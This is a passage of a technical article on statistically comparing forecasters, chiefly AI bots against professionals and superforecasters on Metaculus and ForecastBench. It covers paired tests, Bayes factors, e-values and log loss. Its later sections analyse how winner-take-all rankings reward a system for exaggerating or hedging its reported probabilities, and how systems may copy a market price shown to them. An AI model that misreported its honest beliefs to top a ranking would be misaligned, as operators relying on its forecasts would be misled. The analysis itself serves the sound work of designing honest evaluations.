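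The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is weaker evidence about who is better. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would end up at least 0.26 points apart 93.5% of the time. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The interval in the last row is based on this standard error. The summer data are still compatible with a professional lead of 6 points.

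The results from either season also don't show that the teams are equal. To support that claim, an operator would have to set beforehand the largest gap that wouldn't matter, such as 2 points, and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. Both seasons' intervals extend beyond it.

The professionals outscored the bots on 63 of the 99 spring questions (64%). If each team had an even chance on every question, the professionals would do that well in only about one season in 200. Yet their average lead was tiny, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. As the earlier example of counting wins showed, the forecaster who wins more questions isn't always the better one.

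The score also depends on which bots are compared with the professionals. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

### How many questions it takes

The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 observations, gives the standard error of 1.82. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 99 gives the spread (standard deviation) of the scores on single questions, about 18 points.

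To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an operator needs roughly

n = (2.8 × spread / gap)²

questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With a spread of 18 points and a gap of 1.25, n is about 1,650. That is almost seventeen seasons of 99 questions, by which time bot makers would have replaced every model in the comparison. A single season can reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points.

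The gap in Q2 2025 was far easier to detect. It was 20 points, so about 35 questions would have been enough, even though the spread was larger, at about 42 points.

Similar systems are hard to separate because the gap shrinks faster than the spread. On a yes/no question with true chance q, the spread of the log-ratio score is

100 × √(q(1 − q)) × |log-odds of a − log-odds of b|,

where the log-odds of a forecast are the natural logarithm of its odds. Suppose the true chance is always 80% and A always says so. If B says 60%, the spread is 39 points and A's expected lead is 9.2, so the operator needs about 145 questions. If B says 70%, the spread is 22 points but the lead is only 2.6, and the operator needs about 550. Halving the distance between the forecasts roughly quadruples the number of questions.

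*Who has the best probabilities?* gives an upper bound on the standard error of the difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error after n questions is less than δ/√n. For a typical difference of ten percentage points, it is at most 0.01 after 100 questions, so a lead of more than 0.02 is good evidence that the leader is the better forecaster. Niall MacKay, who wrote the article, once won a World Cup forecasting contest over 64 matches by 0.002 and concludes that his win was probably luck.

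All these calculations assume that the sample shows how much the scores can vary, which may not be true when events are rare. Suppose each event has a true chance of 1%, and A forecasts 0.1% while B forecasts 1%. A scores 0.9 points more than B whenever the event doesn't happen and 230 points less when it does, so A is worse by 1.4 points per question on average. But there is a 37% chance that none of 99 such events happens. In that case A wins every question by the same amount, so the estimated spread is zero and A's lead looks certain under the usual test.

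Even without such extremes, one question can decide the result of a season. If one team gave 2% to the outcome that occurred and the other gave it 40%, that question moves an average over 99 questions by 3 points. Recalculating the average without the largest score shows whether the result depends on that score.

### Comparing two AI systems question by question

Metaculus also runs its own bots, which share a prompt and differ mainly in the model behind them. In spring 2026 it compared 65 of them with each other. The bot using GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, which lets the model think longer before answering, averaged a peer score of 11.32, with an interval from 7.18 to 15.45. The bot using GPT-5.1 at the standard setting averaged 4.56, with an interval from 1.33 to 7.79. Because there were so many participants, the 6.76 gap in peer score is nearly the same as the log-ratio score between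 the two bots, about 6.7.

The slight overlap between the two intervals does not show that the difference could easily be luck. Even if the two averages were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.7, not 3.7, the sum of the two separate standard errors. The interval for the difference would run from 1.5 to 12.0 and exclude zero.

The two bots' average scores are not independent, because both bots answered the same questions and a surprising outcome worsens both scores. A paired test uses this by taking the difference between their scores on each question and measuring how much those differences vary. Suppose the true chance is 80%, A says 80% and B says 75%. The spread is 55 points for A's log score and 44 for B's, but only 11.5 for the difference between them. Testing the bots on different questions would therefore take 38 times as many questions per bot to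 reach the same precision.

Peer scores already remove some of this shared luck, because they subtract the other bots' average score. Two versions of one model probably still have more in common with each other than with the other bots. If their peer scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the GPT-5.1 difference would narrow to about 3.0 to 10.5.

The gap for GPT-5.1 is probably larger than usual, however, because its high-effort version finished first of the 65, and the top entry in a large field has usually been lucky as well as good. The corresponding gap was 2.15 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.74 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

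Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the version with more reasoning won all eight. If each pair were a separate coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, or 0.004. But all eight pairs answered the same questions. If more reasoning makes every model a little more confident, for example, and more confident forecasts happened to score better that season, the version with more reasoning would win in all eight pairs. In the extreme case, eight wins would be no stronger evidence than one. A better test would average the eight differences on each question and then treat the questions as the observations.

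In Q2 2025, however, extra reasoning helped OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although o3 did worse at high effort than at its standard setting. These results make it likely that more reasoning helps most models, but how much it helps is less clear.

### Correlated questions

Metaculus's test treats the 99 questions as independent. If several of them depend on the same event, such as one war or one central bank's decision, they provide less information than 99 independent questions would. For example, if the questions came in groups of three and the log-ratio scores within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would double and the spring interval would widen to about −6.4 to 3.9.

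The standard method for forecasts made in sequence is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average score difference by a standard error that allows for correlation over time:

(standard error)² = (v/n) × [1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)].

Here v is the variance of the differences, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between differences one question apart, two questions apart and further. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the differences on neighbouring questions have a correlation of 0.3 and those further apart have none, the bracket is 1.6 and the standard error grows by 26%. If there is no correlation, the test is essentially the paired t-test that Metaculus uses.

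Analysts have to estimate the correlations from the same data, so they keep only the first few terms of the sum and usually give the later ones less weight. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, warn that the choice of variance estimate can dramatically affect the validity of such tests. In a tournament on mixed topics, the order of the questions is a poor guide to which ones are related, so it makes more sense to group them by subject beforehand and treat each group's average as one observation.

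The Diebold-Mariano test also assumes that the pattern of score differences stays the same over time. That assumption is doubtful in Metaculus's tournaments because bot makers may change their bots during a season. The test can still describe the average difference reasonably well, but its error rate is no longer guaranteed.

### Checking the score as results come in

Ordinary tests also assume that the operator chose the number of questions in advance, but forecasting leaderboards don't work that way. ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, and Metaculus has one that tracks models against professionals over time. Anyone who waits until one system pulls ahead before announcing a result has more than one chance to mistake a lucky lead for a real difference.

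Henzi and Ziegel measured how repeated testing affects the false alarm rate, using simulated forecasters that were equally good on average. A single t-test at the 5% level after 600 events should produce a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 events and stopped at the first significant result, the rate was 12%. In other cases it reached 15%. With unlimited testing, the procedure would eventually produce a false alarm.

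Their alternative can be understood as a bet against the claim that B is at least as good as A on every question. In the interest rate example, B has the better expected log score if the true chance of a cut is below the break-even point of 70.7%. Suppose a bettor has a dollar and the odds are fair for a 70.7% chance of a cut. Following A's forecast of 80%, the bettor puts 80 cents on a cut and 20 cents on no cut. The dollar becomes 0.8/0.707, or $1.13, if the bank cuts, and 0.2/0.293, or $0.68, if it doesn't. The bettor then bets the whole amount on the next question.

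If the claim about B is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can check after every question, stop as soon as the total reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Statisticians call the running total an e-value. If A's forecast of 80% is the true probability for every question, the total grows by about 2.3% per question and reaches $20 after roughly 130 questions.

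This protection reduces power somewhat. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the t-test generally detected real differences more often than the e-value did. More power is lost when forecasts come in before earlier questions have answers, because the bettor can't reinvest money from an open bet. They handle forecasts made h days ahead by running h separate series of bets and averaging the totals. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours in spring, and many stayed unanswered for weeks, so the loss of power there could be severe.

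The claim under test is also very strong, so rejecting it shows only that A was better on some questions. In Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts, for example, there was strong evidence that one of two statistical methods was sometimes better at forecasting rain at Zurich airport three days ahead, but almost none that it was better on average. The two methods had the same average Brier score to three decimals, and the Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.44, yet the e-value was 31.9.

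Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average instead. After each question they compute an interval for the average expected lead so far, and there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. They don't need to assume that the forecasters or the events behave the same way over time. They used the Brier score to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game the interval lay mostly below zero, so the betting odds had been better on average.

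The choice between two AI systems usually depends on which one scores better on average, so Choe and Ramdas's intervals are the better fit. Henzi and Ziegel's test suits a narrower question, such as whether a new version improves on the old one anywhere.

Choe and Ramdas's main method requires a score with known limits. On yes/no questions, Metaculus's restriction on extreme forecasts keeps the log-ratio score within ±691 points, but an interval based only on that range would extend about 189 points to either side after 99 questions, even if we checked the results only once. Their preferred version uses the variation observed so far to narrow the interval, but still leaves some room for a large loss that hasn't happened yet. The ordinary test in the rare-events example left no such room. They also offer an approximate version for scores without limits, but it needs larger samples.

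### When systems can see a market price

A system can do well in a comparison by repeating someone else's forecast. Hiding the rival's forecasts, as Metaculus does, keeps a system from copying them, but the system can still copy the public betting price that many events have.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these questions, the prompt includes the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecasts are due.

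In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market, using results up to 11 August 2026. After a correction for running 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better. The correction is necessary because some entries will look good by chance. Without it, two entries appeared to beat the market. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and luck alone would make about two of those appear to beat the market.

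Those two were the median superforecaster forecast, which beat the price by 0.017 on the Brier score (uncorrected p = 0.017), and a system from the company Cassi AI, which beat it by 0.022 (uncorrected p = 0.004). Dominus argues that it is fair to look at these p-values without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasts before the analysis. That is reasonable, but they were singled out for good results on largely the same questions, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

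ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (−0.077 on the Brier score, compared with −0.084), so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would fall short by about 0.008. Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown, but some of them may have done no worse than that. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than copying the older price would have.

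The value of the market price is clearest in ForecastBench's own models, which answer the same questions with and without it. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecast scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So the typical model had almost no skill on market questions without the price, and its changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate.

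A close match with the price doesn't prove that a system copied it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and objects that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer.) But two good forecasters will also agree most of the time. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Comparing a system's forecasts with and without the price gives much better evidence than a correlation.

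The Forecasting Research Institute interprets its results more cautiously than its headline suggests. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, gives a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-values for the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute says that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. As with Metaculus's spring result, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

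This comparison also lacks the pairing that makes the Metaculus comparison so informative. The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have answers. The AI systems answered different questions later, up to 3,076 of them. To compare the two groups, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. Dominus found that this doesn't fully remove differences in difficulty, because forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their result by only 0.0006. The small number of human forecasts is a bigger problem. The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions is 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.012 based on the intervals Dominus reports.

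A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier post about the benchmark, objected that it compared one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Cassi's system combines several models, which makes the comparison more even.

When A and B both see a price, the log-ratio score between them is A's score against the price minus B's, so it compares how much each improved on the price or made it worse. Suppose the market price is 36% and that is the true probability. If A copies the price and B independently arrives at 45%, A leads by an average of 1.7 points per question without doing any forecasting. That is more than the professionals' lead over the bots in spring.

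An operator who needs the best available number for an event with a liquid market should be happy with a system that uses the market price well, but one who plans to average several forecasts gains little from a system that repeats the price. Adding a dummy entrant that always submits the price is easy and immediately shows whether A, B or both have anything to add. An operator who needs forecasts on questions with no market has to test the systems without showing them a price.

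## Reading the summed score as evidence between two models

An operator can add up the log-ratio scores instead of averaging them, then undo the logarithm. The result is a Bayes factor, which is the probability A assigned to everything that happened divided by the probability B assigned to it. A Bayes factor multiplies the prior odds, so someone who considers two hypotheses equally likely should move to odds of 10 to 1 after seeing data with a Bayes factor of 10.

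Suppose the bank cuts rates, so the ratio is 1.33, and on a second question the ratio is 1.5. The Bayes factor for the two together is 1.33 × 1.5, or 2. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so

Bayes factor = e^(total score / 100).

*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) also describes the log Bayes factor as a difference between two log scores. It compares statistical models with unknown parameters, for which the Bayes factor depends on the prior probabilities a statistician chose for the parameter values. Comparing two AI systems requires no such choice when both have published a forecast for every question.

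### Forecasts that take account of earlier outcomes

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first happened. So the product of a system's forecasts is its probability for the whole record only if each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account.

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a theory of evaluation that he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". Only the forecasts a system issued and the outcomes that followed count, not how the system works or what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. This suits AI forecasters because a bot maker can replace the underlying model mid-season, and the product of the probabilities the bot gave to each outcome that occurred is still the probability it gave to the whole record.

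Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong factor when related questions are open at the same time. Suppose an operator asks about the rate cut twice, in different words, and both questions close before the bank decides. If the bank cuts, the product is 1.33 × 1.33, or 1.78, but the correct factor is 1.33 because there was only one event. If the second question had opened after the decision, both systems would have answered close to 100% and the second ratio would have been about 1.

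Metaculus's tournaments only partly meet the condition. New questions opened before most of the earlier ones had answers. Metaculus reduced the weight of some overlapping questions in the bots' own tournament, but it counted every question in full when comparing bots with professionals. The odds below are therefore probably too extreme.

| Season | Bot team's average | Questions | Total | Odds in favour of the professionals |
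|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 93 | −1,863 | about 120 million to 1 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99 | −124 | about 3.4 to 1 |

The conversion to odds also assumes that every question is scored on the same scale. Metaculus's published limits suggest that it halves numeric scores. If so, those scores have to be doubled before the conversion, which is possible because Metaculus gives a separate average for each type of question. Doubling them raises the odds for Q2 2025 to about 16 billion to 1. It lowers the odds for spring 2026 to about 1.6 to 1, because the bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions that season.

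### What the odds compare

The odds of 120 million to 1 compare the hypothesis that the professionals' probabilities were the true chances on all 93 questions with the hypothesis that the bots' were. The data can favour one hypothesis by an enormous factor even though both are almost certainly false.

So these are not the odds that the professionals are the better forecasters. Metaculus tested that claim with the same scores and got a one-sided p-value of 0.00001. This is strong evidence for the claim, but a p-value is not odds, and the odds here are about a different claim.

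According to Dawid and Musio, when both models are wrong and the observations are independent, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows in proportion to the number of observations times the difference between the models' KL divergences from the truth. The odds therefore grow without limit in favour of the model closer to the truth, even if it is a poor one.

Suppose each event has a true chance of 70%, and A always forecasts 80% while B always forecasts 60%. B then gains an average of 0.66 points on A per question. After 10,000 questions, B should be about 6,600 points ahead, which corresponds to odds of more than 10²⁸ to 1 in its favor. Someone who took those odds at face value would be practically certain that B's forecast was correct, even though it is ten percentage points too low.

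Before that, luck typically affects the total more than B's expected lead does. After 1,000 questions, the expected lead is about 660 points, but luck typically shifts the total by about 1,420. In roughly one such series out of six, the odds would favour A by more than 1,000 to 1, although B is closer to the truth. In the spring result, the standard error is 1.82 points per question, so luck typically multiplies or divides the odds by about six and could easily have produced the odds of 3.4 to 1.

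Bayes factors have a practical use in combining forecasts. Suppose an operator starts by giving A and B equal weight, uses the weighted average of their forecasts, and after each outcome multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by r. This is the updating in Bickel's argument for the log score. However many questions there are, the combined forecast can never finish more than 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 points, below the better system, because it always gives the whole record at least half the probability that the better system gave it.

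However, this method ends up selecting one system, even though a mixture of the two may forecast best. In the 70% example, the simple average of A and B is exactly right on every question, but updating by Bayes factors eventually gives nearly all the weight to B.

### Which system will forecast better on new questions

Someone choosing between two systems usually wants to know which has the higher expected score on new questions of the same kind. The economist Quang Vuong published a test for this in 1989. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are equally close to the truth in KL divergence, and the test allows for both to be wrong.

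If the two models are equally close, A's expected log-ratio score is zero. Vuong therefore took the log-ratio at each observation, averaged the results and compared the average with its standard error:

Vuong's statistic = average log-ratio score / standard error.

If the null hypothesis is true and there are many independent observations, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution, so the usual limits of ±1.96 apply. The statistic is −1.25/1.82, or about −0.7, for spring 2026 and about −4.6 for Q2 2025. This is the same calculation as Metaculus's paired t-test.

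Vuong compared models on the same data used to fit them. A model with more parameters fits such data better even if it predicts no better, so analysts often subtract a penalty for each parameter. Forecasting contests don't need this penalty because forecasts are submitted before the outcome.

Vuong began by checking that the log-ratios vary at all, and this precaution does carry over. If two models always give the same probabilities, every log-ratio is zero and the statistic is 0/0. If their probabilities are almost the same, the bell curve can be a bad approximation. The check is worth making for two versions of one AI model that agree on nearly everything.

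Vuong's test and the Bayes factor can lead to very different conclusions about the same lead. Suppose A leads by an average of 5 points over 100 questions, for a total of 500 points and a Bayes factor of about 150 to 1. If the standard deviation of A's lead on single questions is 20 points, Vuong's statistic is 2.5, which is good evidence that A is better. If it is 100 points, the statistic is only 0.5, and the lead could easily be luck. The Bayes factor is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total. It is the right measure for someone who is sure that one of the two systems has the true probabilities, but anyone who thinks both may be wrong should also consider the standard deviation.

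### Betting at B's odds

In the earlier bookmaker example, suppose A starts with one dollar and bets all its money on each question, divided in proportion to its own probabilities, at odds set by B's. Each question multiplies A's money by r, so its final amount in dollars equals the Bayes factor. Betting this way at the bots' odds, the professionals would have turned one dollar into $3.45 in spring 2026 and into about $120 million in Q2 2025.

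This is Kelly betting, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who described it in 1956. If A's probabilities are right, no other way of dividing the money makes it grow faster in the long run. Putting everything on one outcome can give a higher average return on a single bet, but it loses all the money the first time that outcome doesn't happen. Kelly used the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets" (quoted in Shafer, 2019, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*).

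*The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* has the forecasters bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker with fixed odds. The resulting score is no longer proper, although the paper finds that nearly honest forecasts are an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

Shafer wants scientists to report such winnings instead of p-values, because everyone knows that a bet can succeed by luck. He suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The spring result doesn't merit attention on that scale.

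If B's probabilities are true, the chance that A's money ever reaches $20 is guaranteed to be at most 5%. Every bet is then fair, so A's money averages one dollar whenever A decides to stop. If A stopped as soon as it had $20, and the chance of getting there were more than 5%, its money would average more than one dollar (5% of $20), which is impossible. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. As *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) states it, the chance of ever reaching a given level can't exceed the starting money divided by that level.

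The limit is close to the real chance. Suppose B says 60% every time and is right, while A always says 80%. The win that first takes A to $20 or more leaves it with at most $26.67, so the chance of reaching $20 is between 3.75% and 5%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice.

A has to place each bet before the outcome. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that a betting test makes this requirement hard to overlook, since nobody can carry out a betting strategy without specifying it in advance. The questions also have to come one after another. If the operator asks about the same rate cut twice and multiplies the ratios, A's dollar becomes about $1.17 on average even when B's 60% is right, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

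In Henzi and Ziegel's e-value, the bettor instead gets odds set at the break-even point between the two forecasts. If A's 80% is right, the bettor needs about 130 questions to reach $20 at these odds, compared with about 33 at B's odds. Betting at B's odds is faster because it tests whether B's probabilities are exactly right, and that claim is easier to reject than the claim that B is at least as good as A.

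For the same reason, reaching $20 doesn't show that A is the better forecaster. In the earlier series, where the true chance is always 70%, B is slightly better on the log score, and A's dollar eventually shrinks to almost nothing. Yet A's dollar has about an 81% chance of reaching $20 at some point along the way. The 5% limit doesn't apply, because B's 60% is wrong. Reaching $20 is then a good reason to reject B's probabilities, but not to switch to A. If B bets at A's odds instead, its dollar is certain to reach $20 eventually, so the same series of questions can refute both systems.

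A bettor can discredit a forecaster without having a forecast of their own. In Shafer's example, a sceptic bets against a weather forecaster each day at the forecaster's own prices, choosing the bets on a hunch or a whim. If the sceptic turns $1 into $1,000 in a year or two, the forecaster's probabilities are not credible, even though the sceptic may have no useful forecast for tomorrow.

A's forecasts can contain information that B's lack even when A scores worse. *Who has the best probabilities?* mentions that gamblers who may have overestimated their advantage often bet only part of the Kelly amount and keep the rest in cash. Betting half the money on A's forecasts at B's odds and keeping the other half in cash gives the same result as betting on the average of the two forecasts. In the 70% series, a bettor who follows A loses 0.66 points per question by betting everything but gains 2.2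 by betting half. An operator who finds that A trails B should therefore check whether a mixture of the two beats B before discarding A.

### Log loss in language models

AI developers already compute something very close to the log-ratio score when they compare language models. At each point in a text, a language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Its log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If models A and B divide the text into the same tokens, A's average log-ratio score per token is 100 times the difference between B's loss and A's loss. With a loss of 1.90 for A and 1.95 for B, A leads by an average of 5 points per token.

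The prequential condition holds automatically because each prediction takes account of all the text before it, so the sum gives a Bayes factor. Over a million tokens, a lead of 5 points per token produces a Bayes factor with more than 21,000 digits. That number doesn't help us decide how much better A is, and it compares two hypotheses that are both plainly false, since neither model is the process by which people write. The average lead is much more useful. Its standard error should come from differences between whole documents, because the tokens within one document are far from independent.

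Comparing losses per token is misleading if the models divide text differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, and each one is harder because it covers more text. For example, Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3's tokens averaged 3.94 characters on a sample of English text, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. If a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model gave that sample the same probability, the Llama 3 model's loss per token would be about 24% higher.

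The remedy is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by a length that doesn't depend on the model, usually the number of bytes. (In plain English text, a letter is one byte.) Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Total loss | 500 | 460 |
| Loss per byte | 0.50 | 0.46 |

B gave the text a higher probability and leads by 4 points per byte, although A looks better per token. Developers often divide the loss per byte by ln 2 and call the result bits per byte, which here is 0.72 for A and 0.66 for B.

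The standard calculation slightly understates the probability that a model gives to a text, because the model can usually produce the same text from several sequences of tokens and the calculation counts only one of them.

A more serious problem is test text that was in one model's training data. A model that has memorised an article gives it a very high probability without being any better at predicting new writing. As with forecasts of events, the fairest test uses material that appeared after both models finished training.

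### Comparing models with other proper scores

An operator can also add up each system's Brier scores, or any other proper score, and prefer the system with the higher total. Dawid and Musio show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to the right choice if one of the two models is true. The true model's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of observations, while random variation in the lead grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number, so the true model's total eventually stays higher.

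The total of the Brier scores is not the logarithm of any odds. Multiplying every Brier score by 10 leaves the rule proper and the ranking unchanged, but if we treated the total as a logarithm, this would raise the odds to the tenth power. The Brier score itself doesn't determine which scale would be right.

The total Brier score difference also depends on how the operator groups the questions. Suppose A says 80% and B says 60% on each of two independent events, and both events happen. If the operator scores the events separately, A leads by a total of 0.24. If the operator treats the pair as a single question with four possible outcomes, A leads by 0.18. The four-outcome score here is half the sum of the squared errors, which matches the Brier score used for yes/no events. The log-ratio score is 57.5 points either way.

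Dawid and Musio gave up the logarithm because the Bayes factor can be arbitrary when a model has an unknown parameter. A statistician who wants to assume as little as possible about the parameter may give equal weight to every value it could take, however large. These weights have no finite total, so they can't be probabilities, and multiplying them all by 5 leaves the assumption unchanged but multiplies the Bayes factor by 5.

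They avoid this by using a score that the statistician Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. It depends only on the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the forecast curve at the true answer, and multiplying the curve by a constant affects neither. With the sign changed so that higher is better, the score for a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s is

[2s² − (x − m)²] / s⁴,

where x is the true answer. In the petrol example, if the price is $4.10, A scores 175 and B scores about 44. Measuring in cents instead of dollars divides both scores by 10,000. A still wins, but the size of its lead depends on the unit, which is not true of the log-ratio score.

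With scores other than the log score, it also matters whether the statistician scores all the data at once or one observation at a time. The log score gives the same total either way. Dawid and Musio compare a model in which measurements centre on zero with a more flexible one in which they can centre on any value. When the simple model is true and Hyvärinen's score is applied to the whole data set at once, the flexible model gets the better score in about 16% of samples, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that figure. Scoring each observation with a forecast made from the earlier ones solves the problem, because the simple model's lead then keeps growing. *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) supports the general idea but warns that this difficulty may put users off.

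Even the sequential version can need a lot of data. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) applies a related score to simulated counts. The true model's lead grew steadily, but after 1,000 observations the wrong model still had an appreciable chance of being ahead.

Other scores can be worth these drawbacks when a few strange observations would otherwise decide the result. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) uses them to fit models while limiting how much such observations can distort the fit. The standard tables for likelihood-ratio tests then no longer apply without a correction. That correction is for models fitted to the data. For two systems that have already submitted their forecasts, the paired test of the average score difference works the same way for the Brier score as for the log score.

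## Prizes and rankings that weaken honesty

A proper score encourages honesty only if the reward rises in proportion to the score. Many operators rank systems by total score and reward only the winner. A system then gains by raising its chance of coming first, which can require reporting a probability other than its honest one.

Suppose A and B are compared on a single yes-or-no question. A estimates a 70% chance of yes, and B reports 60%. Under any strictly proper score, the system that gave more probability to the actual outcome wins. By its own estimate, A therefore has a 70% chance of winning whether it reports 61%, 70% or 100%, so exaggerating does not hurt its chances.

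If A can't see B's forecast, it can raise its chance of winning by exaggerating. Suppose A's honest forecast is 70%, and it assigns equal probability to B forecasting 60% or 80%. A forecast of 70% beats 60% only if the answer is yes and beats 80% only if the answer is no, so A has a 50% chance of winning. A forecast of 90% wins whenever the answer is yes, which gives A a 70% chance.

### When beating a rival is worth a bonus

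Forecasters often care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled a forecaster who receives a proper score plus a bonus for doing better than a rival. They found that such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

A simplified version shows why. Let A receive its Brier score plus a bonus w if it beats B, and suppose A thinks B's honest report could fall anywhere from 0% to 100% with equal probability, whatever the outcome. A higher report then overtakes more of B's possible reports, which helps if the answer is yes and hurts if it is no. If A believes p, its best report is

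p + w(p − 1/2),

or the nearest limit if this falls outside 0% to 100%. With a bonus of 0.5, which is twice the gap in Brier score between a perfect forecast and a constant 50%, A turns a belief of 70% into a report of 80%.

System A could be perfectly calibrated in its beliefs and still look overconfident, because events that it calls 80% likely happen 70% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it, here by reading 80% as 70%. The correction can't distinguish between beliefs above 83%, because A reports all of them as 100%.

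Lichtendahl and Winkler also studied the equilibrium in which both forecasters compete. In the simplified version, B's exaggeration spreads out its reports, so A overtakes fewer of them when it shifts its own report by a given amount. When each system responds best to the other, a system that believes 70% reports about 77%, and a system that believes anything above roughly 80% reports 100%.

As a remedy, they developed joint scoring rules, based on the idea that forecasters share business instead of competing for it, and showed that these rules are strictly proper. The rules work if the operator controls the whole reward, but they can't remove an outside bonus, such as the customers an AI system gains by topping a public ranking.

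### Why more questions don't always help

The problem can persist even in a long contest, where luck matters less. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead of the others gains by hedging.

Suppose A and B answer 11 independent questions. A correctly gives the likelier answer to each an 80% probability, while B always says 50%. Under the Brier score, A gains 0.21 on B when the likelier answer is right and loses 0.39 when it is wrong. To beat B, A needs the likelier answer to be right on at least 8 questions, which happens 84% of the time. If A reports 65% instead, it gains 0.1275 or loses 0.1725 per question, so 7 are enough. Its chance of winning rises to 95%, even though its expected lead falls by a quarter.

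Monroe and colleagues prove that adding questions doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. When the true chances are all 90% or 10%, there are at least 32 questions, and the uninformed rivals stay close to 50%, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by moving every report 20 percentage points towards 50% than by staying within about 4 points of the truth. In a very long contest the informed forecaster wins almost surely either way, so the benefit of misreporting is tiny.

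A system that is behind has the opposite incentive. Suppose A trails B by 30 points on the log-ratio score with one question left, and both believe the probability of yes is 60%. If both report 60%, A loses for certain. If A reports 85% instead, it gains 34.8 points on B when the answer is yes, so by its own estimate it has a 60% chance of overtaking B.

Between these cases, Monroe and colleagues find conditions under which two forecasters are approximately honest. Each must estimate its chance of winning at roughly 20% to 80%, and the final margin must be uncertain enough that any single question has only a small effect. An extra point then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score.

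These conditions are hard to meet. The proof requires the total difference in Brier scores to have a standard deviation above 4. If the true chance is always 80%, A forecasts 80% and B forecasts 60%, reaching that level takes more than 625 questions. By then A's expected lead is 25, over six standard deviations, and B has almost no chance of winning. The theorem therefore applies to much more evenly matched systems, such as two whose errors differ from question to question but average out.

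### What happens with more rivals

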